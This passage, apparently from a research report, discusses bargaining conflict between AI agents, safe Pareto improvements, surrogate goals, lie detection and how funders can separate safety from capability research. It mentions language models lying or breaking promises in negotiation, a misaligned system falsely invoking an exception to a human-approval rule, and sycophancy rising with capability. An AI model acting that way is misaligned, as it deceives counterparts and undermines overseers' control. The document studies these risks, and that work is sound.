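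### How loyal agents could end up in conflict

The argument starts from a future in which several powerful AI systems act for different companies or states. Aligning each system with its owner doesn't remove the conflicts between the owners. But fighting destroys resources, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, which still influences the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities according to the Center's *Research* page, illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory. If the territory is worth 100 to each, country A would win a war 60% of the time, and a war would cost each side 20, then A can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting and B 40 − 20 = 20. If they instead let a trusted simulator draw the winner with the same odds, A can expect 60 and B 40. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 is also better than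 war for both.

Private information can prevent such a settlement. If A believes it would win 80% of the time and B believes A would win only 30%, A expects 60 from a war and B expects 50. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. They could show each other evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Torges adds that two systems might interpret the same evidence differently because they started from different assumptions, which could come from something as minor as the random numbers used to start a training run.

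A settlement also has to last. If A could use its share of the territory to build a stronger army and return for the rest, B may prefer to fight now. Better ways to make binding commitments would help.

Incompatible ideas of fairness are harder to fix, as in the earlier sale where one side insisted on 81 and the other on 70. The two systems could look for a common standard, but every standard favours someone, so they would have to bargain over the standard too. Torges concludes that the same problem reappears at each level. He accepts that reasonable systems might resolve it by deliberating, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

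The last step in the argument is that the losses grow with the power of the systems involved. This is plausible because better weapons make wars more destructive, but a more destructive war also leaves more room for a settlement. If each side in the example lost 30 by fighting instead of 20, the two mistaken countries would expect 50 and 40 from a war, and a deal would become possible. Greater power might therefore make conflicts rarer as well as worse. The argument still holds if the added damage outweighs the drop in frequency, but nobody has data on how the two compare for AI systems.

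### Which steps call for early work

Some of these problems can be left to later systems, which may be much better at verifying each other's claims and binding themselves to a settlement, and which could build the war simulator themselves. Standards of fairness and hasty commitments need earlier attention, because a system may adopt a standard or make a commitment before it can think carefully about it.

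Torges argues that developers are better placed to agree on a bargaining standard than their future systems will be. A developer today can't tell which standard would favour its future systems, so it has little reason to fight over the choice. A more far-sighted system could work out which standard suits it and would push for that one.

Separate development adds to the problem. Failing to agree usually lowers a system's reward, so it learns to agree with the partners it meets in training, but not necessarily with systems from another company. Research on people weakly supports this. Most studies find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but distrust of strangers could explain the difference just as well.

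Developers could let their systems practise together, or test each new system against existing ones before release. Torges warns that testing against existing systems might encourage companies to race, since the first system released would set the standard for the rest. In his simple model, developers who know about the problem are sure to coordinate only if one of them moves first and the others adapt. In a close race, they may settle on incompatible designs before seeing one another's choices.

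The case for early work is therefore strongest for research that identifies which standards and commitments developers should avoid locking in, and much weaker for research that makes agents better at ordinary haggling.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's main proposal, the safe Pareto improvement, avoids the question of what is fair. It must leave no side worse off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. The Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with an early version of the idea, from 2016. He later developed the general theory with Vincent Conitzer.

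*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, A and B, that both want a desert with oil in it. Each appoints an expert agent to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, their armies fight a devastating war. The countries could also stay unarmed and send only a leader to make the demand. The payoffs would then be the same, except that each country would get 1 instead of −3 if both demanded the desert. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the other country −5, so by default both will arm.

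The countries can escape this by jointly instructing their agents not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to their country. The agents then face the same payoffs as in the table, so they should demand or hold back just as they would have before. But if both demand, the result is a harmless dispute between unarmed agents, which serves as a surrogate for the war.

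Each country gains 4 whenever there would have been a war. If each agent demands the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, both demand it in one case out of 16, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The expected gain is larger if war was more likely, and the countries lose nothing if there would never have been a war. They don't have to predict how their agents will bargain, or agree on who deserves the desert.

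The formal condition is

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for each country

where Γ is the original game, Γˢ is the game the agents are told to play, Π is the outcome they reach, and u is its true value to the country.

To show that the example meets this condition, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. They also assume that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if multiplying each player's payoffs in one by a positive constant and then adding a constant gives that player's payoffs in the other. The second assumption is less secure for language models, whose choices can depend on how a situation is described.

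### Deflecting a threat

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. In the example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

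Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 70% of the time, and the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage to Bob's business. The original threat then does Bob an average of 0.3 × $1,000 = $300 of damage, while carrying out the surrogate threat does him none. Alice still has a 70% chance of getting her way and expects to spend 0.3 × $100 = $30.

She therefore has no reason to object to the arrangement, but she also has no reason to switch threats. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about advertisements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a version in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal.

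### Why this adds little power to win

DiGiovanni emphasises that these methods do not change bargaining power. Each side makes the same demands as before, and in the desert example each country is still equally likely to get the oil as it was without them. Training an agent to hold out for a better price makes it harder to bargain with, whereas giving it a surrogate goal only makes failed negotiations less harmful.

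There is also a little experimental evidence about side effects. The researchers behind the advertisement example built 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They wanted models to give in to both equally often, and compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning on examples of the desired responses
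- a three-step procedure, in which one prompt detects a surrogate threat, a second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third, with no mention of surrogate goals, gets the model's response
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure worked far better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure also interfered least with other decisions. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it shifted the models' likelihood of preventing the burning by roughly 1% to 5%, while fine-tuning shifted it by about 9%.

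Both methods had at most a very small effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, maths and coding. The tests were meant to check for damage to the model's abilities, but the scores also suggest that a surrogate goal doesn't make a model more capable in general.

The infrastructure that AI bargaining needs is riskier than the theory, because the ability to make credible commitments can be used for harm as well as good. Theoretical work does little to spread this ability, but building tools for commitment may do more.

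### Where safe Pareto improvements could fail

Making conflict less harmful can tempt people to bargain harder. In the unarmed desert game, a country's true payoff is higher if it demands than if it holds back, whatever the other side does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Each country would therefore like its agent to demand every time. If a country secretly arranges this while the other agent still treats a clash as if it were war, it will often get the whole desert. So each side needs some assurance that the other's agent really values a clash at −3.

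DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards for this assurance. The first requires an agent to demand the same whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. The second also requires that the agent would have demanded the same had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. For example, an agent that always demands 60% of a resource, but would have demanded only 50% had it expected a refusal, meets only the first standard. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary. If it is, developers may have to give a system its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, which would make the timing urgent.

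Agents may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that submit programs to bargain for them. When two suitable programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for both, which the paper calls renegotiation. DiGiovanni reports that under certain conditions each agent would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. But the result assumes that agents commit simultaneously, don't expect non-participants to bargain harder against them, and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Real systems may not meet any of these conditions.

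Some games have no safe Pareto improvement unless the players have extra options. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. If both drivers keep going, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second 0.

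The drivers agree to write their choices on paper and then act according to a fixed rule. The rule turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 is unchanged. For example, if the first driver writes "keep going" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Neither driver is worse off, whatever they write, and the structure of the game is the same.

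The improvement is only partial, though. If both drivers write "keep going", the rule has to give each of them −2. The proposed scheme achieves this on average by randomly choosing between a real collision and both swerving, so they still have to collide in 5 cases out of 12.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and larger in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays out depending on what they write, such improvements exist in almost every game that isn't zero-sum or equivalent to a zero-sum game. But all of these schemes require joint, binding commitments, which hostile parties may be unable to make.

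In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied promises that others can check by watching what happens. One example is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Compliance is easier to verify than an agent's private valuation of a clash, although others may discover a violation only after it has done damage.

The main practical question is still whether a threatening agent would believe in the surrogate goal and target it. The language-model experiments didn't test this, because no real opponent decided which threat to make. They also used old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the agents could only give in or refuse. In more complicated situations, it may be unclear which harmless threat corresponds to a harmful one.

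Well-meant safety rules could also stop an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's example is a rule that a system may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed or cut off its overseers, the system could not get that approval. He suggests an exception for this case and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because a misaligned system might claim that the exception applies. Giving the system its surrogate goal in advance, with human approval, would avoid the problem.

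### Detecting deception and measuring conduct

Other bargaining research helps people notice when an agent is misleading them or harming someone. The 2025 paper *Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, presents a method for detecting lies told by human players in Diplomacy. The method extracts the moves that a message proposes, then uses an AI agent's estimates of the position to compare what would happen if the recipient went along and the sender either kept the deal or broke it. An offer is suspicious if it looks attractive but the sender would gain a lot by breaking it. The method combines this comparison with features of the text.

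The detector raised fewer false alarms than a language model, which flagged many truthful messages as lies. This matters because most messages in Diplomacy are honest. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, a detector that catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so users would soon learn to ignore it.

The detector relies on strategic judgment that researchers first developed to play the game well, so work on stronger players contributed to it. A liar could also use the detector to find lies it would miss. But a user who runs it on incoming offers gains protection without becoming more persuasive, so the detector is a clearer defensive contribution than training another negotiator.

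Measuring conduct is harder when researchers can't tell malice from incompetence, as with the language models that broke promises in Diplomacy. Several grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation fund work on this problem. Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 to develop a usable definition of intent, including shared intent. Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $500,000 to model how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another, by simulating what would have happened if the first agent had acted differently.

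A third grant, of $347,424, went to Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan for measures of how cooperative AI agents are. Their measures count both whether an agent is inclined to promote others' welfare and how competently it does so. Including competence has practical value, but it combines propensity with capability, and developers could use such a score to train more capable agents.

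According to DiGiovanni, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to run its own tests for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that reject a safe Pareto improvement because of a clear reasoning mistake. The Center wants to share any failures it finds with safety teams at AI companies. It is focusing on narrow mistakes because broader changes to how models bargain could have harmful side effects.

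### The 2026 funding call

The call that Hammond announced in June 2026 offers up to $10 million for research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different people and organisations. Grants go up to $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other, so ten of the largest would use up the fund. It covers four areas:

| Area | What it would fund | Connection with bargaining |
|---|---|---|
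| Sandboxes and testbeds | Simulated markets and workflows that span several organisations | Places to observe negotiations, which developers could also use for training |
| Science of agent networks | Studies of how abilities emerge in groups of agents and how groups fail | Could detect collusion or spreading conflict that tests of two agents miss |
| Agent infrastructure | Stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitment | Could make promises more reliable without making agents more persuasive |
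| Oversight and control | Ways to monitor deployed agents and limit collective harm | Could catch harmful agreements as well as failed ones |

The argument about conflict best supports work on infrastructure, because agents that can verify commitments have more ways to settle a dispute. Work on testbeds carries the most obvious risk of advancing capabilities. Applications closed on 9 August, and Hammond expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

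### Whether capable systems would solve the problem themselves

More capable systems may learn to avoid wasteful conflict without special research. Language models already reach a deal in nearly all the routine negotiations researchers give them, and Noam Brown expects their understanding of others to keep improving. DiGiovanni partly agrees, writing that safe Pareto improvements "will likely be used by default".

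He replies that this is likely but not certain. Ability in other areas may not carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and he reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. An early system, or the people in charge of it, could also rule out these improvements by mistake. If 95% of powerful systems would avoid catastrophic conflict anyway and research raised this to 96%, it would prevent a fifth of the remaining failures, which could be worth a lot if each one were a disaster. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured whether research has such an effect.

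Greater capability helps with some causes of conflict more than others. It doesn't give systems a shared standard of fairness, and it wouldn't stop a system from trying to harm its rivals, which it might do, for instance, if training rewarded it for outperforming them. Research on how such spite arises could be useful even if developers fail to align their systems in other respects.

A related objection is that an aligned system would consult its overseers before doing anything drastic. This should prevent many conflicts, but the overseers may be unreachable in a fast-moving crisis, or may have approved the commitment that caused it.

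On balance, the objection is strong against research that teaches agents everyday bargaining, at which they are already improving through general progress, but weaker against research on mistakes that a more capable successor couldn't undo.

### Whether companies would pay for it

Companies have good reasons to fix agents that lose deals, and there is already some commercial demand for automated negotiators. Hammond agrees that market forces will solve some problems between agents, but expects others to "fall through the gaps".

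The gaps are easiest to see where a company's failures harm others. A seller loses revenue if its agent drives customers away, but bystanders suffer much of the damage if two companies' agents disrupt a shared system. Torges thinks compatible behaviour could emerge by trial and error, as developers adjust systems that interact badly. This should work for frequent, minor failures, but not for a conflict so destructive that developers have no chance to adjust their systems afterwards.

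Companies might still cooperate on a solution once they know about the problem. Torges points out that an agreement on compatible features would be largely self-enforcing, because a developer that deviated from it would also harm its own system. Google DeepMind's part in the June call suggests that at least one leading developer takes the wider problem seriously. But work on catastrophic conflict itself has attracted little money. The Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026.

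### Critch's ranking of research areas

Andrew Critch raised a different objection in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, a 2020 essay that rated fields by how much they help prevent human extinction. He gave a low rating to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains agents that interact with one another. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger people. He gave a much higher rating to work on holding AI systems and their makers accountable.

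Critch thought the most helpful projects in the field would be those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent destructive conflicts. But he worried that even these projects would help machines cooperate at the expense of people, who might gradually lose influence.

He rated a whole field as it stood in 2020, before language models could negotiate, so his rating is weak evidence about safe Pareto improvements or lie detectors. The worry about excluding people still applies to work that only makes agents better at agreeing, but much less to the oversight research in the 2026 call, which could help people find and stop agreements that harm them.

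## How a funder can tell a safety contribution from a capability contribution

Critch rated whole fields, but a funder has to choose between individual proposals, usually before anyone has results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* list five things that reviewers consider:

- Impact: how important the results would be for society.
- Feasibility: whether the team is likely to succeed.
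- Neglectedness: how likely it is that very similar work would soon happen without the grant.
- Risk: whether the project might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants manage that risk.
- Cost-effectiveness: whether the budget suits the work.

Risk and neglectedness are the criteria that matter most for spillover. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), proposals with significant commercial value are less likely to score well on neglectedness because such work can typically attract other funding.

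This rule probably filters out some capability research, such as work on a better purchasing agent. But a proposal that would help companies a lot could still score well on neglectedness if no company is pursuing it yet.

The risk criterion should catch that proposal, but it gives reviewers no method for estimating the risk. In its course, the Foundation advises researchers to err on the side of caution and consult safety-oriented peers, because a decision to publish is often irreversible.

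Other funders' published criteria are less direct about spillover. The June 2026 call, described in full in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists eight considerations. One is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. None explicitly mentions harmful side effects, though the last leaves room for each funder's own concerns. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations puts relevance to global catastrophic risk first among its necessary criteria for new benchmarks. This criterion helps to select benchmarks for dangerous abilities, but developers could also train on those benchmarks.

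Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report safety metrics and capability side effects together. A funder could use five questions to ask for a forecast of both.

### What would the project release?

A project can produce a theorem, a measurement, an environment or a trained agent. These outputs differ in how much work remains for someone who wants to build a stronger negotiator.

| Output | What another developer could do with it | Example |
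|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Use the idea when designing an agent | Safe Pareto improvements |
| Measurement | Find weaknesses and choose between models | Rates of broken promises in Diplomacy |
| Environment | Train an agent in it | TextArena |
| Trained agent | Use it immediately or train it further | Cicero |

The risk usually increases from the top of the table to the bottom. Before paying, a funder can also check what applicants plan to publish.

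But an output's type only indicates how easily others could use it, not how much they would gain. A general idea about planning could eventually matter more than an agent that plays one small game. A prompt, such as PieArena's scaffold, can be as easy to use as a trained agent. Many projects produce several outputs, so a proposal for a "benchmark" may include the agent that scored best on it.

### What counts as success?

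Reviewers can tell what behavior a project would encourage by working out how particular events change its score. In the earlier example, the seller's item costs 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. The table compares three scores for this sale: the seller's own gain, the joint gain, and the joint gain minus 20 points for each lie.

| Event | Own gain | Joint gain | Joint gain with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
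| An honest deal at 70 replaces a failed negotiation | +30 | +60 | +60 |
| A lie raises the price from 70 to 85 | +15 | 0 | −20 |
| A lie secures a deal at 85 that would have failed | +45 | +60 | +40 |

Scoring joint gains removes the reward for lying about the price but not the reward for lying to close a deal. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to discourage the lie in the last row. A proposal described as rewarding cooperation may therefore still reward deception.

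A funder needs only the scoring rule to do this exercise. But the exercise doesn't show what else an agent would learn, and measuring joint gains leaves out harm to outsiders, such as a cartel's customers.

Funding only research on games in which all players share one score would be a poor way to avoid this problem. The Foundation considers such work significantly less likely to have a high impact, because it thinks the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. Research on those failures will usually involve some skill at claiming value.

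### Does training help beyond a matched control?

If a project trains a model, the funder can ask for a small pilot in which one group of models practises bargaining and a matched control group gets the same amount of ordinary training, as in GAMESMITH.

At the earlier estimate of $600 in computing costs per SPIRAL run, a pilot with three runs in each group would cost $3,600, plus staff time. If scores vary by about 0.5 points between runs, that would be enough to detect a difference of a little over one point, but not a much smaller one.

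The tests should cover persuasion, deception and planning as well as maths, since a bargaining project could plausibly improve any of these. Even if no gains transfer to other tasks, the trained agent may be better at exploiting people in negotiations. A lack of transfer in a small model is also weak evidence about a large one, and the comparison can't be used to assess a theorem.

### Does the score merely track general capability?

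Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to detect this. They use "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread.
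2. Find the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differ most. This combination, the first principal component, gives each model a single capability score.
3. Score the same models on the safety benchmark, with higher numbers meaning safer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The single capability score for chat models came from the results of 26 models on 12 capability benchmarks. It captured 70.8% of the variation in those results, so it keeps most of the information about capability but not all of it.

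The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings. With no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% if the rankings agree completely and −100% if one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

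| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

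Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely related to general capability. Tests of moral knowledge tracked capability, while tests of ethical behaviour did not, but they warn against assuming that this pattern holds elsewhere without measuring it.

A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and models' general capabilities suggests that the scores will rise as models improve generally, so a grant for raising them may add little to safety. The correlation doesn't show that the benchmark will make AI more capable, so the test is mainly a check on the claimed safety benefit.

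A negative correlation between capability and safety scores can reflect a problem that general progress won't fix, or just the way a benchmark is scored. More capable models were more sycophantic, which suggests the first. WMDP is an example of the second, because it gives lower scores to models that know more about dangerous subjects. A benchmark of coercive ability could work the same way, and anyone who wanted a more coercive agent could then train it to score low.

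### Applying the correlation test to bargaining

The earlier comparison of language models' Diplomacy scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings was only a rough version of this test, because the ratings correlated just 62.1% with the capability score Ren and colleagues used.

The same formula can compare two bargaining scores. For the seven PieArena models in the earlier table, the squared differences between their ranks for honesty and for share of the surplus add up to 94. The correlation is therefore 1 − 564/336, or −68%, so the models that took more of the surplus tended to be less honest. However, share of the surplus isn't general capability, and with only seven models the true correlation could be close to zero.

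Even with 26 models, the estimated correlation is very uncertain. If the true correlation were 40%, a sample of that size could easily produce an estimate anywhere from about 0% to 70%. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, which makes the effective sample smaller. So a funder shouldn't accept a benchmark at 38% and reject one at 42%.

Small changes to a scoring rule can greatly change how closely the score tracks a model's accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it combines calibration with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

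A promise-keeping score has a similar problem if it counts honest mistakes as broken promises, as the Diplomacy tests did. Counting only promises the model could have kept would remove much of this problem. Researchers could check whether the model was able to keep a promise by directly instructing it to carry out the promised action.

### How much sooner would the results arrive?

A funder should apply the earlier formula for a project's speed-up, (1 − q) × d, separately to the safety result and the capability result. Here q is the chance that others would soon do similar work, and d is the delay if they didn't.

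Suppose a project would produce a lie detector and a stronger negotiating agent. Without the project, each would arrive 10 months later unless others soon built it. If there is a 20% chance that others would soon build the detector and a 90% chance that they would soon build the agent, the project brings the detector forward by 8 months on average and the agent by 1 month.

If there is a 50% chance that the project would go ahead without the grant, the grant's expected effects are 4 months and half a month. This lowers the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it can make a grant less important but can't turn a harmful one into a good one.

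These inputs are mostly guesswork. Funders could improve their guesses by recording them when they approve a grant and checking two or three years later whether another group produced similar results.

### Weighing safety months against capability months

The answers to the five questions lead to two estimates, which a simple formula combines:

value = S × w − C × h

S is how many months sooner the grant brings safety results, and w is the value of having them a month earlier. C is how many months sooner it brings capability results, and h is the harm of having those a month earlier. The grant does more good than harm if S × w is greater than C × h.

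For example, suppose a project brings safety results forward by 12 months and capability results by half a month. These numbers are invented, as are the months and weights in the examples that follow. The project is worth funding unless getting capability results a month sooner does over 24 times (12 / 0.5) as much harm as getting safety results a month sooner does good. A project that brings safety results forward by 2 months and capability results by 3 is worth funding only if getting safety results a month sooner does over 1.5 times as much good as getting capability results a month sooner does harm.

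The funder also needs to compare proposals by value per dollar, because a grant with positive value might still do less good than the same money spent elsewhere.

Research that brings AI capabilities forward by months can do harm because safety researchers need time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development gives them less time to make progress at each level of capability. But waiting also has risks. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models step risk, which comes from each gain in capability however fast it happens, and state risk, which builds up every month that people use a dangerous system. Slower progress adds state risk, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce later risks.

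Suppose the next step carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a month of safety research would lower it by 0.2 percentage points. If a month of waiting adds 0.05 points of other risk, reaching that step a month early raises the total risk by 0.15 points. If waiting adds 0.3 points, reaching it early lowers the total by 0.1 points, so h is negative.

Most people who worry about advanced AI think that h is positive today, but it might not stay positive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that another year of delay might reduce the total risk, but predicts that the danger from other technologies would eventually outweigh the benefit of waiting longer if alignment research has diminishing returns.

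The value of h also depends on the result. Getting a slightly better way to train small models a month early is much less harmful than getting all AI progress a month early. The next example uses the same weights for several projects, which assumes that their results are about equally important.

### Three invented proposals

Suppose a funder receives three proposals. One team wants to build a negotiation environment, train an agent in it through self-play and release both. Another wants to measure how often agents break promises they could have kept. A third wants to find out when safe Pareto improvements still work if agents can't fully verify each other's commitments.

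| | Self-play environment | Promise-keeping benchmark | Theory of safe Pareto improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Environment and trained agent | Measurement and a few example scenarios | Theorems |
| Success means | One side gets a larger share | Agents keep more promises | No side ends up worse off |
| Gain beyond a matched control | Possible, needs a pilot | None unless someone trains on it | Not applicable |
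| Score tracks general capability | Probably | Less likely if it excludes honest mistakes | Not applicable |
| Safety months | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Capability months | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Highest acceptable h/w | 0.67 | 6 | 24 |

The environment gets 2 safety months because researchers could also use it to study deception and breakdowns in negotiation. It would look more like a safety contribution if the team rewarded joint gains, penalised lies and kept the trained agent private.

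The benchmark gets 1 capability month because it would show developers which agents fail to carry out their plans, and fixing that failure makes an agent more useful. Its 6 safety months depend on whether the team can tell mistakes from broken promises.

The theory gets the highest grade partly because few groups work on it and companies have little reason to pay for it. A funder may well think it important enough to support generously. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to help set up Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University, though the grant was for the whole lab, not specifically for safe Pareto improvements.

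The theory's estimate of 12 months is also the least certain, because it assumes that developers will eventually use the results. If there is only a 10% chance of that, the expected gain is 1.2 months and the highest acceptable ratio falls from 24 to 2.4, below the benchmark's. Ren and colleagues are generally sceptical of long chains of abstract argument about how AI systems will behave. Their objection applies to the claim that real AI systems will meet the assumptions of theorems about games, though not to the theorems themselves.

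### How worldviews change the answer

Funders can agree on how many months of safety and capability progress each grant would bring and still disagree about which grants to make. A funder who mainly fears conflict between AI systems will highly value a month of safety progress in this field, and may think that more skilful agents would avoid some conflicts. One who fears misuse will worry more about people using a persuasive agent for fraud or coercion. One who fears losing control of AI may think that agreements between loyal agents don't address the main problem, and that greater skill at influencing people would make a disloyal system much more dangerous.

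The table gives each of these funders different weights and shows the value of the three proposals.

| Main fear | w | h | Self-play environment | Promise-keeping benchmark | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 2 | 1 | +1 | +11 | +23.5 |
| Misuse | 1 | 4 | −10 | +2 | +10 |
| Loss of control | 0.2 | 6 | −17.6 | −4.8 | −0.6 |

With these weights, a funder who fears conflict would support all three projects, and one who fears loss of control would support none. But the projects rank in the same order in every row, because the theory has more safety months and fewer capability months than the benchmark, as does the benchmark compared with the environment. The order would be the same for any positive weights, provided the same weights apply to all three projects.

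Equal weights are a strong assumption. A funder who fears loss of control might find a good test of promise-keeping much more useful than a theory of bargaining. If that funder valued the benchmark's safety months at more than 1 each instead of 0.2, the benchmark would be worth funding even though the theory would not be.

Bucknall and colleagues similarly write that, for safety research in general, the risk of advancing dual-use capabilities could be a reason not to pursue a project at all, depending on the project and on how much risk the people involved will accept. If a funder published its main concerns and roughly how much weight it gives each, applicants and critics could more easily see why it rejected a proposal.

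### SPIRAL in retrospect

SPIRAL does poorly on most of the five questions:

- It produced a training method and public code that others could reuse.
- Its negotiation game rewarded only the player who gained more.
- Its general gains looked large before another group compared the same games with ordinary training data.
- Its main scores were for maths, science and general knowledge, so they measured capability directly.
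- It may have brought its method forward by 2.4 months, on the earlier rough estimate.

It is hard to name a safety result that arrived sooner because of SPIRAL. With S at zero, the project's value under the formula is −2.4 × h. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding, with an estimated effect of 0.72 months, has a value of −0.72 × h. The harm is probably small, since well-trained models gained little from the games.

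A funder who asked these questions in advance might still have approved the grant that probably supported SPIRAL, because the benchmark Jaques and Levine proposed would have looked more like the promise-keeping proposal than the self-play one. The correlation test might have raised doubts about the proposed benchmark's moral reasoning part, since scores on a moral knowledge benchmark closely tracked capability.

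### Conditions on a grant

A funder can deal with some of this uncertainty by attaching conditions. For the self-play environment, staged release could work as follows:

1. The team runs a pilot with a matched control and reports any general gains.
2. Outside reviewers get private access to the environment and the agent, and look for deception, exploitation and errors in the scorer.
3. The team publishes its results. It releases the environment only if the reviewers find little harmful spillover, and keeps the trained agent private.

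Suppose these conditions lower the capability months from 3 to 1 and the safety months from 2 to 1.5, because fewer researchers can use the work. The value then rises from 1 to 2 for the funder who fears conflict, and from −10 to −2.5 for the funder who fears misuse. The second funder should still reject the proposal because its value remains negative.

Funders can add such conditions to their existing procedures. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, uses two-page outlines to decide which applicants to invite to submit a full proposal. Internal and external reviewers then give detailed feedback, which applicants can use to revise their plans. That would be a good time to ask for a release plan or a pilot.

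According to the joint call, Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects through a series of one-year awards that depend on progress. It could therefore ask for evidence on spillover before paying for a second year. It usually makes awards as gifts and leaves the intellectual property with the researchers, so it would have to write any limits on release into the award.

A condition on changes of plan would have been particularly relevant to SPIRAL. A team funded to build a benchmark would have to tell the funder and answer the five questions again before developing a training method instead. The condition would be harder to enforce for a grant that supports a whole laboratory, where several funders may pay for the same researchers.

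Gan's model gives another reason not to commit all the money at the start. In the model, a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing power for safety research before learning how well such research works, unless the research also advances capability. The model concerns AI companies, not charities, but a funder could benefit from learning how much the research advances capability before deciding on the rest of a grant.

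A scoring rule that excludes general capability works better than a note in the documentation asking people not to misuse a benchmark, because the note is easier to ignore. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used one part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had presented that part only as a comparison for the test of bias.

Conditions also have drawbacks. Review takes time, and junior researchers need publications to get their next job. If the conditions are too strict, good applicants may turn to a funder with looser ones.

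### How the tests can fail

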